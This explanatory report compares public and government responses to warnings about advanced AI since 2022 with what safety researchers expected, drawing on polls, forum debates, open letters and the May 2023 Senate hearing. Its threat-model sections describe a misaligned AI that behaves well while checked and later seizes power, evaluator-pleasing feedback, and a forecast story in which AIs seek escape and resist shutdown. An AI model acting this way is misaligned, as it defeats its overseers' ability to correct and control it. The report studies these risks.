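# Public and Government Responses to Warnings About Advanced AI Since 2022, Compared with What Safety Researchers Expected

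## Who the researchers are and how a response is measured

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a small number of researchers had already spent years worrying that advanced AI might end in catastrophe. Many of them also assumed that the public and governments would ignore the danger until it was too late, which Matthew Barnett calls the assumption of an inattentive humanity. Since then there have been open letters, Senate hearings, new laws and frequent opinion polls. Some people who follow the subject think society recognized the danger faster than the researchers expected, while others see a lot of talk and very little that would stop a dangerous system. They disagree partly about facts, but in good part because they measure different things, so the terms need to be defined before the events are described.

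### What safety researchers fear

Safety researchers are people who work mainly on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. Their central fear is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. This would require an AI system that has the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use it, and that people have put somewhere it could do damage, such as a power grid or a cloud computing service. The tendency could arise without malice. An AI system is "misaligned" when its behavior conflicts with what its developers or users intend, and ordinary training can cause this by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old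 spot. In another, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was right, but no better at getting answers right.

The coin error is harmless in a game, but researchers worry about the same kind of error in a frontier model (a model at or near the highest general capability at the time), and above all in superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. In the usual scenario, a very capable system has goals slightly different from the ones its makers wanted. It behaves well while people are checking so that nobody changes it, and eventually takes power because power helps with almost any goal. Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people, or permanently takes control from them. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* judged that existing systems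 showed early signs of the relevant abilities, at levels too low to enable such an outcome. It also noted that some experts find the scenario implausible, either because they think AI will never become that capable or because they expect monitoring to catch the problem first.

### Where they work and how far they disagree

AI safety researchers numbered a few hundred in 2022 and around a thousand by 2025. They work at AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind), at universities, in government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and at nonprofits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is among the oldest and most pessimistic of the nonprofits. Much of the researchers' work appears on two online forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and never in a journal.

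McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety researchers for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024 and found more disagreement than expected. Seven accepted the AI takeover story to some degree and two rejected it. One of the two, Alex Turner, pointed out that language models had not turned out to misread every request by taking it too literally, and thought a takeover would happen only if a human ordered one. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and was more concerned about extreme inequality becoming permanent, which she put at around 5%. Daniel Filan imagined AI systems running the economy by themselves and leaving humans a sort of wildlife preserve, perhaps Australia.

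They also disagreed about politics. Seven wanted regulation, most often safety tests that a model must undergo before release, while two said they were unenthusiastic about it. Three favored some form of slowdown in AI development, and three thought that campaigning for a pause was a mistake. Three also said that the field had long underestimated what it could achieve by winning public support and getting policy passed, and that for years most people in it had treated governance as a dead end. People who had dismissed politics had little reason to predict it carefully, which matters when judging their forecasts. These counts are minimums because not every subject came up in every interview. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the interviews leave out the most pessimistic part of the field.

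*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* later measured this spread of views, using answers collected in February 2026 from 59 people at a small conference on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100 was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Respondents defined losing power differently, and some would not count a future in which human values still steer events. When asked which kinds of work most needed more resources, they ranked advocacy and policy near the top, and only 15% picked technical safety research. The older view that governance was a dead end had clearly become less common. Critics objected that the organizers had drawn the guests heavily from one intellectual circle, which one critic guessed accounted for perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject.

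Safety researchers are also not typical of AI experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and asked how far they agreed with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" averaged 2.93 among academics and 1.29 among safety researchers. The claim that people overstate catastrophic risks averaged 3.27 and 1.57, respectively. The gaps are wide, but the safety researchers' averages come from only about ten people, roughly 9% of the sample. More than three quarters of all respondents still agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

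Even specialists in AI risk are often thinking about something other than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three areas of risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030, and found no consensus. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power at 23.5%. A government can therefore respond vigorously to one AI danger without acting on another, so a law against faked videos tells us little about how that government regards extinction risk.

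### A ladder of responses

"Society is responding" can mean that a person has read an article or that a regulator has fined a company. The responses below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Rung | What counts |
|---|---|
| Awareness | People have heard of the risk. |
| Worry | People tell a pollster that it concerns them. |
| Stated support | The share of people who favor a policy when a pollster describes it to them. |
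| Salience | How much the issue matters to people unprompted: whether they name it as the country's main problem, or vote on it. |
| Official attention | Hearings, speeches, summits, government reports. |
| Pledges | Companies or governments promise to do something, with no legal penalty if they don't. |
| Binding rules | A legal requirement with a penalty. |
| Enforcement | An authority uses the rule: it inspects, fines, sues or blocks. |

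These responses do not have to happen in order. A government with emergency powers can restrict a model that few voters have heard of, and public worry can stay high for years without leading to a law.

Binding rules also differ widely in what they require. A transparency law makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents, but does not let the state block a model. In pre-release testing, the government or an outside body examines a frontier model before the public can use it. Such testing counts as a pledge if companies submit to it voluntarily, and as a binding rule if the law requires it and punishes refusal. Responses can also weaken. Preemption, in which a US federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject, can remove rules that states have already passed, whether or not Congress replaces them.

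### Why polls can mislead

Most evidence about the lower rungs comes from polls, and polls on unfamiliar policies are easy to misread, partly because people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* calls this acquiescence bias, reports that it is stronger among less educated and less informed people, and recommends making respondents choose between two opposing statements. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* describes the same problem in research on conspiracy theories, where agree-or-disagree and true-or-false questions are typical.

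In 2023 a one-sentence public statement called for making extinction risk from AI a global priority, and pollsters then used the sentence as an agree-or-disagree question. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of American voters agreed with it, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. Acquiescence would produce a gap in this direction, but so might other differences between Harvard students and the electorate, and the two surveys were a year apart. We therefore can't tell from the gap how much of the 70% is due to acquiescence.

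Another trouble is that a question can offer a benefit and leave out the price. In January 2003 Pew Research Center asked Americans about military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, and 68% were in favor. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support fell to 43%. A poll that asks about "safety standards" for AI without mentioning slower medical research, higher prices or a Chinese lead is a question of the first sort. (A poll that mentions only the costs would be no fairer.)

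Few people have a settled view on how a government should license frontier models, so most respondents form one when asked, relying mainly on the question itself. Wording matters even on subjects that people have thought about. In 2005, 51% of respondents favored letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", while 44% favored letting doctors "assist" them "in committing suicide". Wording probably changes answers about AI policy at least as much. Pollsters can address this by asking about the same policy in several ways, including its costs and counterarguments, and checking whether the answers converge.

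Measuring salience requires a different sort of question. Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and offers no list of answers. After the 2008 presidential election, 58% of voters picked the economy from a list as the issue that had mattered most to them, but only 35% named it without one, even during a financial crisis. The question also has to come early in the interview. People who have just answered questions about a topic are much more likely to mention it, so a poll that spends ten minutes on AI before asking about the nation's problems will overstate AI's salience.

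Stated support and salience can therefore differ widely even when both are measured accurately. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies. Just before the November elections, voters in a survey covered in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) ranked living costs well ahead of AI as a concern.

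A hypothetical example shows what the gap means to a politician. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a congressional district. Of these, 210,000 (70%) tell a pollster that they back a pause in frontier AI development, and 3,000 (1%) name AI as the country's main problem. The sitting legislator won the last election by 8 points, or 24,000 votes, and is thinking of voting against a pause. In the worst case for the legislator, all 3,000 want the pause and will vote against anyone who opposes it. The other 207,000 supporters of a pause vote on other issues, such as rent and hospitals. If half of the 3,000 voted for the opponent last time, only the other 1,500 switch sides. Each switch takes a vote from the legislator and gives one to the opponent, so the lead shrinks by 3,000 votes to 21,000, or 7 points.

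So the legislator can ignore the 70%, and will be tempted to if an AI company with money to spend is on the other side. But if the legislator had won by only 1,500 votes, the same defectors would have changed the result. The 1% is also a strict measure, since people sometimes vote on their second or third concern. An accident can quickly make the issue salient to voters, and then it matters a lot that 70% were already in favor. Legislators may also act without pressure from voters, because the arguments persuade them.

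### What "outpaced" means

Claiming that a response outpaced what researchers expected requires a dated record of what they expected. What somebody in 2026 remembers having thought in 2021 is poor evidence, because people tend to revise their memories to fit later events. Stefan Schubert uses "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how far people will act to avert a foreseen disaster, and someone can be fairly accused of it only on the basis of forecasts they actually made.

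The outcome also has to be on the same rung as the expectation. A prediction that there would be no binding rules is tested by whether such rules were adopted, not by how worried people are. Levels of worry do test a prediction that the public would never care, whether or not a law has passed.

A calendar comparison shows whether the response came earlier or later than the expected year. A capability-adjusted comparison measures the response against how powerful AI is at the time. The two can give opposite results. Suppose a researcher wrote in 2020 that Congress would pass its first binding rule on frontier models in 2032, when AI could do tasks that take a skilled person one hour. Suppose Congress then passes the rule in 2026, when AI can do tasks that take eight hours. The rule is six years early by the calendar but late relative to AI's capability, because AI can already do much longer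 tasks than the researcher expected it to do by then.

By the calendar the rule is six years early and the researcher was far too gloomy. But going from one hour to eight takes three doublings (one to two, two to four, four to eight). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the average doubling time for the length of task that AI agents can handle alone at seven months since 2019. Three doublings at that pace take 21 months, so AI passed the one-hour mark 21 months before the rule arrived. By capability, the rule is nearly two years late. In general:

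lag = doubling time × log₂(capability when the response came ÷ capability when the researcher expected it)

The answer depends on how we measure AI progress. A doubling time of four months would make the lag 12 months, and task length is only one way to measure what AI can do. In this example, the researcher misjudged the technology more than the politics.

Calendar time is a useful measure because dates are easy to check, and because legislatures take a certain number of months to hold hearings and draft bills however fast the technology moves. Measuring by AI's capabilities is closer to what the researchers feared, since by "too late" they meant after AI had become too powerful to control, not after a particular year. But few forecasters wrote down what they thought AI would be able to do when politicians finally acted, so somebody has to reconstruct their expectations, which leaves room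 for wishful thinking.

"More than expected" is a different claim from "enough". A researcher who expected nothing, and who thinks nothing short of a halt would suffice, could truthfully call a new transparency law both a pleasant surprise and hopelessly inadequate. Another, who thinks society will handle most of the problem by default, might find the same law a little disappointing but sufficient. Old forecasts can show whether a response was surprising, but not whether it is adequate, which depends on how dangerous AI is and what would make it safe. The *International AI Safety Report* lists as an evidence gap the difficulty of saying when a model is likely enough to undermine human control that safeguards should be mandatory.

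## What researchers expected before ChatGPT

Safety researchers seldom wrote forecasts about politics before 2022. Their views on governments and the public appear mostly as passing remarks in essays, forum posts and debates about how AI would develop. They expected little from governments, some because they thought there would be no time to respond, and others because they thought politicians would bungle the response however long they had. Other researchers worried less about government indifference than about what governments would do once they took an interest.

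### A basement and no time for politics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and became the field's best-known pessimist, described the fastest version in a June 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He called it a "brain in a box in a basement" (*Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*). In his scenario, a small team tries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Working in a basement for a while, the team adds some deep insights of its own to the published science and produces an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Each improvement makes the AI better at improving itself further. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion, or a fast takeoff.

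Yudkowsky's evidence for such a sudden jump came largely from chimpanzees. Their brains have almost the same areas as ours, and the two lineages split only about five million years ago, yet chimpanzees do no science. He inferred that a fairly small change in a mind's design can produce a large jump in ability, and he expected a single project to make that jump while everyone else still relied on human brains. Speed would then widen the gap. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a person would do a year's worth of human thinking in about 31 seconds. Yudkowsky expected the explosion to take weeks or hours, which would leave a legislature almost no time to respond.

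On these assumptions it hardly matters how sensible politicians are, because nobody outside the project sees anything alarming until it is over. Even Yudkowsky's own organization, then called the Singularity Institute, planned to keep its most important insights private.

He did have a low opinion of governments as builders of AI. He told the audience that when governments try to develop AI, the result is "nothing", because officials want a progress report within two years and because the most senior people in AI are often those who have failed at it longest. We can infer little from this about whether governments would regulate an AI that somebody else was building.

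Hanson thought that intelligence consists of many small pieces, which many groups would develop in different places, so nobody would get far ahead. This would leave much more room for a political response, because AI would improve over years and in plain view. When Hanson debated Yudkowsky at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, the audience voted on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control far more of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Hanson (2011) reported in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that Yudkowsky's side fell from 45 votes to 32 and his own from 40 to 33.

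### Why there would be no fire alarm

Six years later, Yudkowsky (2017) gave a reason for pessimism that applies even if AI progress is visible. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who feigned apathy responded only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Each student was checking the others for signs of worry while trying not to show any.

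A fire alarm breaks this deadlock because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by walking out. It works even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky couldn't remember a single alarm that had turned out to be for a real fire.

Yudkowsky argued that there would be signs of advanced AI approaching but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because people can always dispute what an advance means. When a computer wins at chess or Go, skeptics can reply that the game was easier than it looked, and he agreed with them about chess. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how far away it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and he ran one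 three years later.

Leading AI scientists had written that they would believe AGI was close once they could see how to build it with their current tools, their daily work no longer felt difficult, and an AI seemed smart to them in conversation. Yudkowsky thought that only a working AGI would meet those conditions. He also suspected that people who confidently predicted long timelines had no model behind their predictions. At a conference, he asked a panel of famous researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were sure AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a high score on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, AI performance on that test improved greatly, but it did not reach the score the panelist had ruled out.

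Yudkowsky was writing mainly for researchers and donors who meant to start on AI safety "later". His argument supports a forecast about governments only if we also assume that they wait to act until everyone agrees there is an emergency. That assumption is false, since European governments restricted genetically modified crops while scientists were still disputing the danger. One reader also pointed out that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them from childhood, so a society could in principle rehearse its reaction to AI milestones.

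Yudkowsky did predict that any general panic would come about by coincidence, perhaps because of a Hollywood movie, and would focus on "relatively trivial dangers". This is hard to test, because almost any wave of alarm could be called a coincidence. His point about conversation is easier to check. After November 2022, millions of people found an AI impressive to talk to, while experts went on arguing about how close it was to AGI. So he was right that people would dispute this sign, but wrong that it would appear only with AGI.

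### Doubts about the people in charge

Yudkowsky's essay also makes an argument about competence, which he called the law of continued failure. Suppose a country lets people access their bank accounts using only a nine-digit number, and thieves steal a hundred million of these numbers. Yudkowsky expected the country to keep blundering, because a country able to respond well would never have adopted the system. If this is right, extra time or a clearer warning doesn't help much.

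MIRI (2013) asked on its blog how well policymakers would handle the invention of AGI. In *Elites and AI*, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, asked whether the world's elites would manage it just fine and answered "probably not". His reasons for concern included the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War, as well as the chance that AI would arrive suddenly. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky recalled never having had much hope of approaching some AGI project thirty years later and persuading its builders to use research results that would make their AI safe.

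In May 2020 Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, compared the COVID-19 pandemic with a slow takeoff, in which AI transforms the world over years. Optimists hoped that a slow takeoff would let people learn from smaller crises, act on warning signs and agree in time that the problem was serious. Krakovna argued that most of the world's institutions had all of these chances during the pandemic and wasted them. She concluded that unless institutions improved, people should not expect a slow takeoff to go well by default either.

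This argument was more damaging than the basement scenario because it did not depend on AI arriving overnight. But the pandemic is mixed evidence for it. Governments acted late, but then took the threat seriously enough to close schools and borders and pay for vaccines that arrived within a year. Contrary to the law of continued failure, South Korea also learned from an earlier mistake. After handling an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, badly in 2015, it changed its rules on emergency testing, and in early 2020 it did far better than most countries.

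The bleakest text of the period is Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post of April 1, 2022. The title and the closing exchange were an April Fools' joke, but the rest was serious. As *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarized it, humanity was very likely doomed, because making advanced AI safe is extremely hard and nobody had a plan that could plausibly work. What remained was to raise the odds of survival anyway. Yudkowsky measured this "dignity" on a logarithmic scale:

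dignity = log₂(chance of survival ÷ chance of extinction)

Each doubling of the odds of survival earns one point, so going from a 0.1% chance to 0.2% counts for about as much as going from 33% to 50%. On this scale, a weak law could be well worth having even if everyone would probably die anyway.

He had little faith in warnings. He expected people who understood the danger to lose out to "more comforting voices", and he didn't think fear would make people more reasonable. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, he thought, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. But he wrote that the problem wasn't primarily social or political. His near-certainty rested mostly on the technical difficulty, so a better political response than he expected would not by itself have refuted him. He also wrote that he had tried for a while to avoid panicking people, which means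 some of the public silence about extinction risk had been deliberate, and that this hadn't particularly worked.

Few shared his certainty. A colleague commented that most people working full-time on the problem thought doom was much less likely than he did, and one reader who upvoted the post put the chance of success at about 30%.

Paul Christiano, who had earlier led OpenAI's work on making language models safe, published the fullest reply to Yudkowsky in June 2022. He agreed with much of the technical worry but expected AI to have large visible effects before it could overpower anyone, and thought AI systems could help demonstrate the danger convincingly. Yudkowsky had discussed plans in which a careful laboratory uses a powerful AI to impose a limited policy on the world, such as restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano answered that achieving such a policy through ordinary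 politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but was still much more likely than humanity's survival was by Yudkowsky's estimate. He argued that ruling it out would require extreme confidence about how governments work. He also thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how forcefully governments would react to a company that tried to seize that sort of power.

### Sleepwalk bias and forgotten disasters

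Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, had already raised a general objection to this sort of pessimism, noting that people often predict disasters that others then avert. His examples included Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing to prevent a revolution, forecasts of exhausted resources, and the Y2K computer bug. He thought this happens mainly because it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will react to it, and because people mix up predictions and warnings.

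A warning and a prediction can give different probabilities for the same disaster. Suppose a disaster has a 50% chance of happening if nobody acts and a 5% chance if people do, and there is a 90% chance that they will. The warning is "50% unless we act". The correct prediction is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5% = 9.5%. Somebody who predicts 50% is much too gloomy, but announcing that figure may prompt people to act, which makes the prediction wrong. Optimistic predictions can also make themselves wrong. If people hear 9.5% and relax, so that the chance of action falls from 90% to 50%, the risk rises to 27.5%. Schubert saw this danger, and wrote that sleepwalk bias was no reason to work less on existential risk. He also allowed that people who had thought about such risks for years might have overcome the bias, or even overcorrected for it.

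When commenters pressed him on cases where people really had sleepwalked, Schubert added a list of conditions that make it more likely:

- The disaster comes too fast for anyone to react.
- It is unclear whether it will happen, or hard to see coming, as with the financial crisis and "possibly AGI".
- People can see it, but voters care more about other things, as with climate change.
- Conflict or free riding gets in the way, as in 1914 and again with climate change.
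- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

Yudkowsky believed that AI met nearly all of these conditions. The basement scenario is the first, the fire alarm essay is an argument for the second, and "Death with Dignity" relies on the last two. So the two men could agree about how societies behave and still disagree about AI if they had different expectations of how visible its progress would be. Neither had systematic evidence about societies. One commenter offered the *Titanic* and Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union as cases where people had wrongly trusted others to act sensibly. Schubert replied that he claimed only that sleepwalking is rarer than people think. Another reader observed that settling this would require someone to collect a representative sample of old warnings and see how they turned out, which is hard.

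In late 2022 Schubert applied the idea to a forecast by Marius Hobbhahn, a safety researcher, who had written a story of the coming decades at least partly before ChatGPT came out. In the story's 2030s, hackers steal a drug company's AI model and publish it, and somebody uses it to make a pathogen that kills about 1,000 people. No major law follows, and the media move on within a week. Another AI tries to found a cult whose members would break into a data center and free it. A medical AI resists being switched off until people physically destroy the facility. The public is concerned, but forgets each incident as quickly as "an oil spill in the 2010s or a crypto scam in 2022".

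Schubert found this implausible. An oil spill is a familiar kind of accident and doesn't normally make people expect many more spills. But harm from a new, poorly understood technology that becomes more powerful every year suggests that worse is coming, so it should alarm people far more.

The comparison is weak even on its own terms. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for months and broke up the agency that oversaw it, and BP eventually agreed to pay about $20 billion. But Congress passed no major new law on drilling safety, so Hobbhahn's cynicism seems more justified on that point.

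Hobbhahn forecast high worry and official attention, but ineffective rules. In the story, AI safety enters the culture wars during the 2020s, and decent bills pass only after legislators add unrelated demands. By the 2030s the public is calling for regulation, as it did with banks after 2008, and governments pass laws that "basically achieve nothing" except better poll ratings. Hobbhahn was describing what the world might look like if transformative AI became feasible around 2036, and did not claim much confidence in the details.

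### Why so few campaigned to slow AI down

Very few researchers who thought AI might kill everyone demanded laws to slow it down, and distrust of government was only part of the reason. In August 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander set out the usual answers to why they hadn't, which he called the question readers most often asked about AI safety. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, he imagined oil companies and environmental activists going to the same parties, and wrote that AI safety really worked this way. Safety advocates had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had provided much of Anthropic's early funding.

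Alexander's main argument was that slowing some AI developers would let others overtake them. A shaming campaign would hurt the companies most sensitive to public criticism, which were the ones that took safety seriously. If they slowed down, companies such as Facebook would take the lead, and if American law slowed all American companies, China would. He asked readers to choose between OpenAI building superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 and China in 2048. He admitted that he had made up the dates, but the choice depends on them. A four-year delay may not be worth having a careless developer build superintelligence, but a thirty-year delay might allow enough time to make it safe.

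He also thought that safety researchers had a lot to lose. AI companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Most other AI researchers were neutral or friendly, but might come to regard safety advocates the way Texas oilmen regard environmentalists.

Alexander did not rule out government action. He cited Europe's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power as rules that had effectively stopped an industry. He suggested several routes to regulation, including a coalition with labor unions and privacy advocates, and rules that would benefit the biggest companies by shutting out their competitors. He also expected things to "get really crazy" before AI could threaten human survival, and thought more people might then want something done. But he found nobody with a plan. The AI policy specialists he asked said that somebody else was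 probably working on one, or that it might be a secret.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a retrospective, describes AI safety as a field that worked as quietly as possible because publicity might set off a race to superintelligence. The fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which warned of the danger, helped motivate OpenAI's founding. Researchers who kept quiet for this reason thought powerful people might well pay attention to warnings but draw the wrong conclusion.

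Katja Grace answered Alexander in December 2022 with AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published three weeks after ChatGPT's release and before there had been much political reaction. Grace called the lack of interest in the subject notable and "misjudged". Many safety researchers hoped to build a safe superintelligence before somebody else built a deadly one, and Grace asked why they gave so little thought to preventing the deadly one from being built. "Slowing down" could mean moving money and people to other projects, or halting a type of work until there was good reason to think it safe. Grace wrote on Twitter that colleagues had "like eighteen reasons" for dismissing the idea, and disputed those reasons.

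Safety researchers debated, among other things, which older technology AI resembled. Some argued that governments had easily blocked genetically modified crops and new nuclear plants because economies didn't yet depend on them as they do on fossil fuels. To them, advanced AI seemed more like the crops because it didn't exist yet. Others answered that officials listen to experts more than to vague public unease. One recalled that President Obama had asked his science advisers about Bostrom's book and concluded that it needed no attention because the threat was not immediate. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, objected that computers would keep improving during a pause, so AI might advance abruptly when development resumed, which would make a takeover easier.

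### What governments were already doing

By November 2022 there was evidence against some of these expectations. The leading AI systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, came from well-funded companies that sold access to them, and the public could see them improve from year to year. As Matthew Barnett later stressed, this was strong evidence against the idea that AGI would be built in a basement. It did not rule out a sudden jump in capability inside a large company, which Yudkowsky had allowed for in 2017 when he gave substantial probability to there being little sign of AGI outside some new Manhattan Project "until Hiroshima".

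Governments had also begun to regulate AI without waiting for a catastrophe. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed its AI Act, which would ban a few practices, impose safety duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and allow fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. In March 2022, while the act was still a draft, China brought into force binding rules on recommendation algorithms, which require companies to register influential algorithms with the state and to let users switch off personalized recommendations.

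But neither set of rules was about losing control of AI. The Commission's draft classified systems by their use and had no category for a general-purpose model that might be dangerous in itself. The strongest American measure of the period, the October 2022 limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China, was meant to keep China behind. That is closer to the race Alexander feared than to the indifference others expected.

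Of the reasons for pessimism, the belief in a sudden takeoff was the hardest to test in advance, because it implies that little happens beforehand. Distrust of government could be tested sooner, but only if forecasters said what governments would fail to do and by when. Hardly any did, though Daniel Kokotajlo's year-by-year scenario from 2021 is a partial exception. A researcher who expected governments to regulate hiring software and ignore extinction risk would have been right until ChatGPT's release.

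## Open letters, first polls and Senate hearings, November 2022 to July 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on November 30, 2022. By the end of January, 60% of American adults had heard of products like it, according to a telephone poll of 805 people by the Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023). The interviewers also asked how worried people were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". A quarter were very worried, and another 30% somewhat worried. In 2015, 44% had given one of those two answers to the same question, so worry had risen by 11 points, about twice the poll's margin of error.

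Before anyone had published an open letter about extinction from AI, most Americans had already told a pollster that they worried about it. Researchers who expected the public not to care were wrong about how much people worried, and would have been nearly as wrong in 2015. But the worry had little to do with the news. People who had heard a lot about recent AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing, so many were probably thinking of intelligent machines from films.

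The day after the poll came out, Stein-Perlman (2023) shared the results with other safety researchers in *The public supports regulating AI for safety*. He reported that 55% "say AI could eventually pose an existential threat". This slightly overstates the result, because the poll asked about worry, and people can worry about something they think is unlikely.

In February, Microsoft put an OpenAI model into its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, urged a *New York Times* columnist to leave his wife, but Microsoft kept it on the market. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had spent a decade writing about the technical limits of AI, later told the Senate that the episode had frightened him into working on policy instead.

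### A six-month pause

OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on March 14. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Meanwhile, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and governments would set up new regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and make developers liable for harm. The institute did not ask anyone to withdraw existing products or stop AI research in general.

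The letter asks whether we should let machines spread propaganda, whether we should automate away all jobs, and whether we should build "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace us, but it does not use the word "extinction". This allowed people with very different worries to sign. Among them were Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honor), Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, Elon Musk, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, also signed, as did Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, who had expected institutions to handle AI as badly as they had handled the pandemic. But Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, noted that few people at the leading laboratories had signed.

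Fortune (2023) reported that the open letter had more than 1,100 signatures on March 29, and the total eventually passed 31,000. Some early signatures were fake because the letter leaked before the organizers were ready to check them.

Scott Alexander had argued in 2022 that slowing the careful companies would let careless ones or China overtake them. The Future of Life Institute answered in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. It also thought the companies might privately welcome a pause that bound their rivals too. It cited a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted some experiments on recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety rules. But the institute conceded that the measures it wanted would take longer than six months, so a pause short enough not to harm the companies that observed it was probably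 too short to make the next model safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. In an article for TIME on March 29, he wrote that humanity was unprepared for superhuman AI and had no plan to prepare. He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted governments to shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and lower the legal limit on computing power as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, governments should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

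Several safety researchers replied that this made sense only for someone as certain of doom as Yudkowsky. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at under 20% would have much more to lose from a nuclear war. His defenders said he was describing how states already treat the spread of nuclear weapons, and pointed out that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. But China, unlike Iraq and Syria at the time, has nuclear weapons.

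Within a day, a reporter asked the White House press secretary about the article at a briefing. Yudkowsky also wrote that, according to friends, people outside the industry who heard about extinction risk for the first time often said that maybe nobody should build AGI. He said he had not expected this reaction and that it gave him a tiny flash of hope.

### Hinton's departure and the Senate hearing

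In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, announced that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He also thought companies should not build much larger systems until they knew whether they could control them. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2017 that leading scientists would not believe AGI was close until somebody had built it, but Hinton changed his mind because of chatbots that were still far short of AGI.

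On May 16, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on AI. Richard Blumenthal, its Democratic chairman, began by playing a recording of a software imitation of his voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. The witnesses were Marcus, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer.

Extinction came up early, but only briefly, in the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing transcribed in *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Altman talked about jobs, and Marcus pointed out that he had still not told the senators his worst fear, which probably wasn't unemployment. Altman then said that the industry might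 "cause significant harm to the world", but did not mention extinction.

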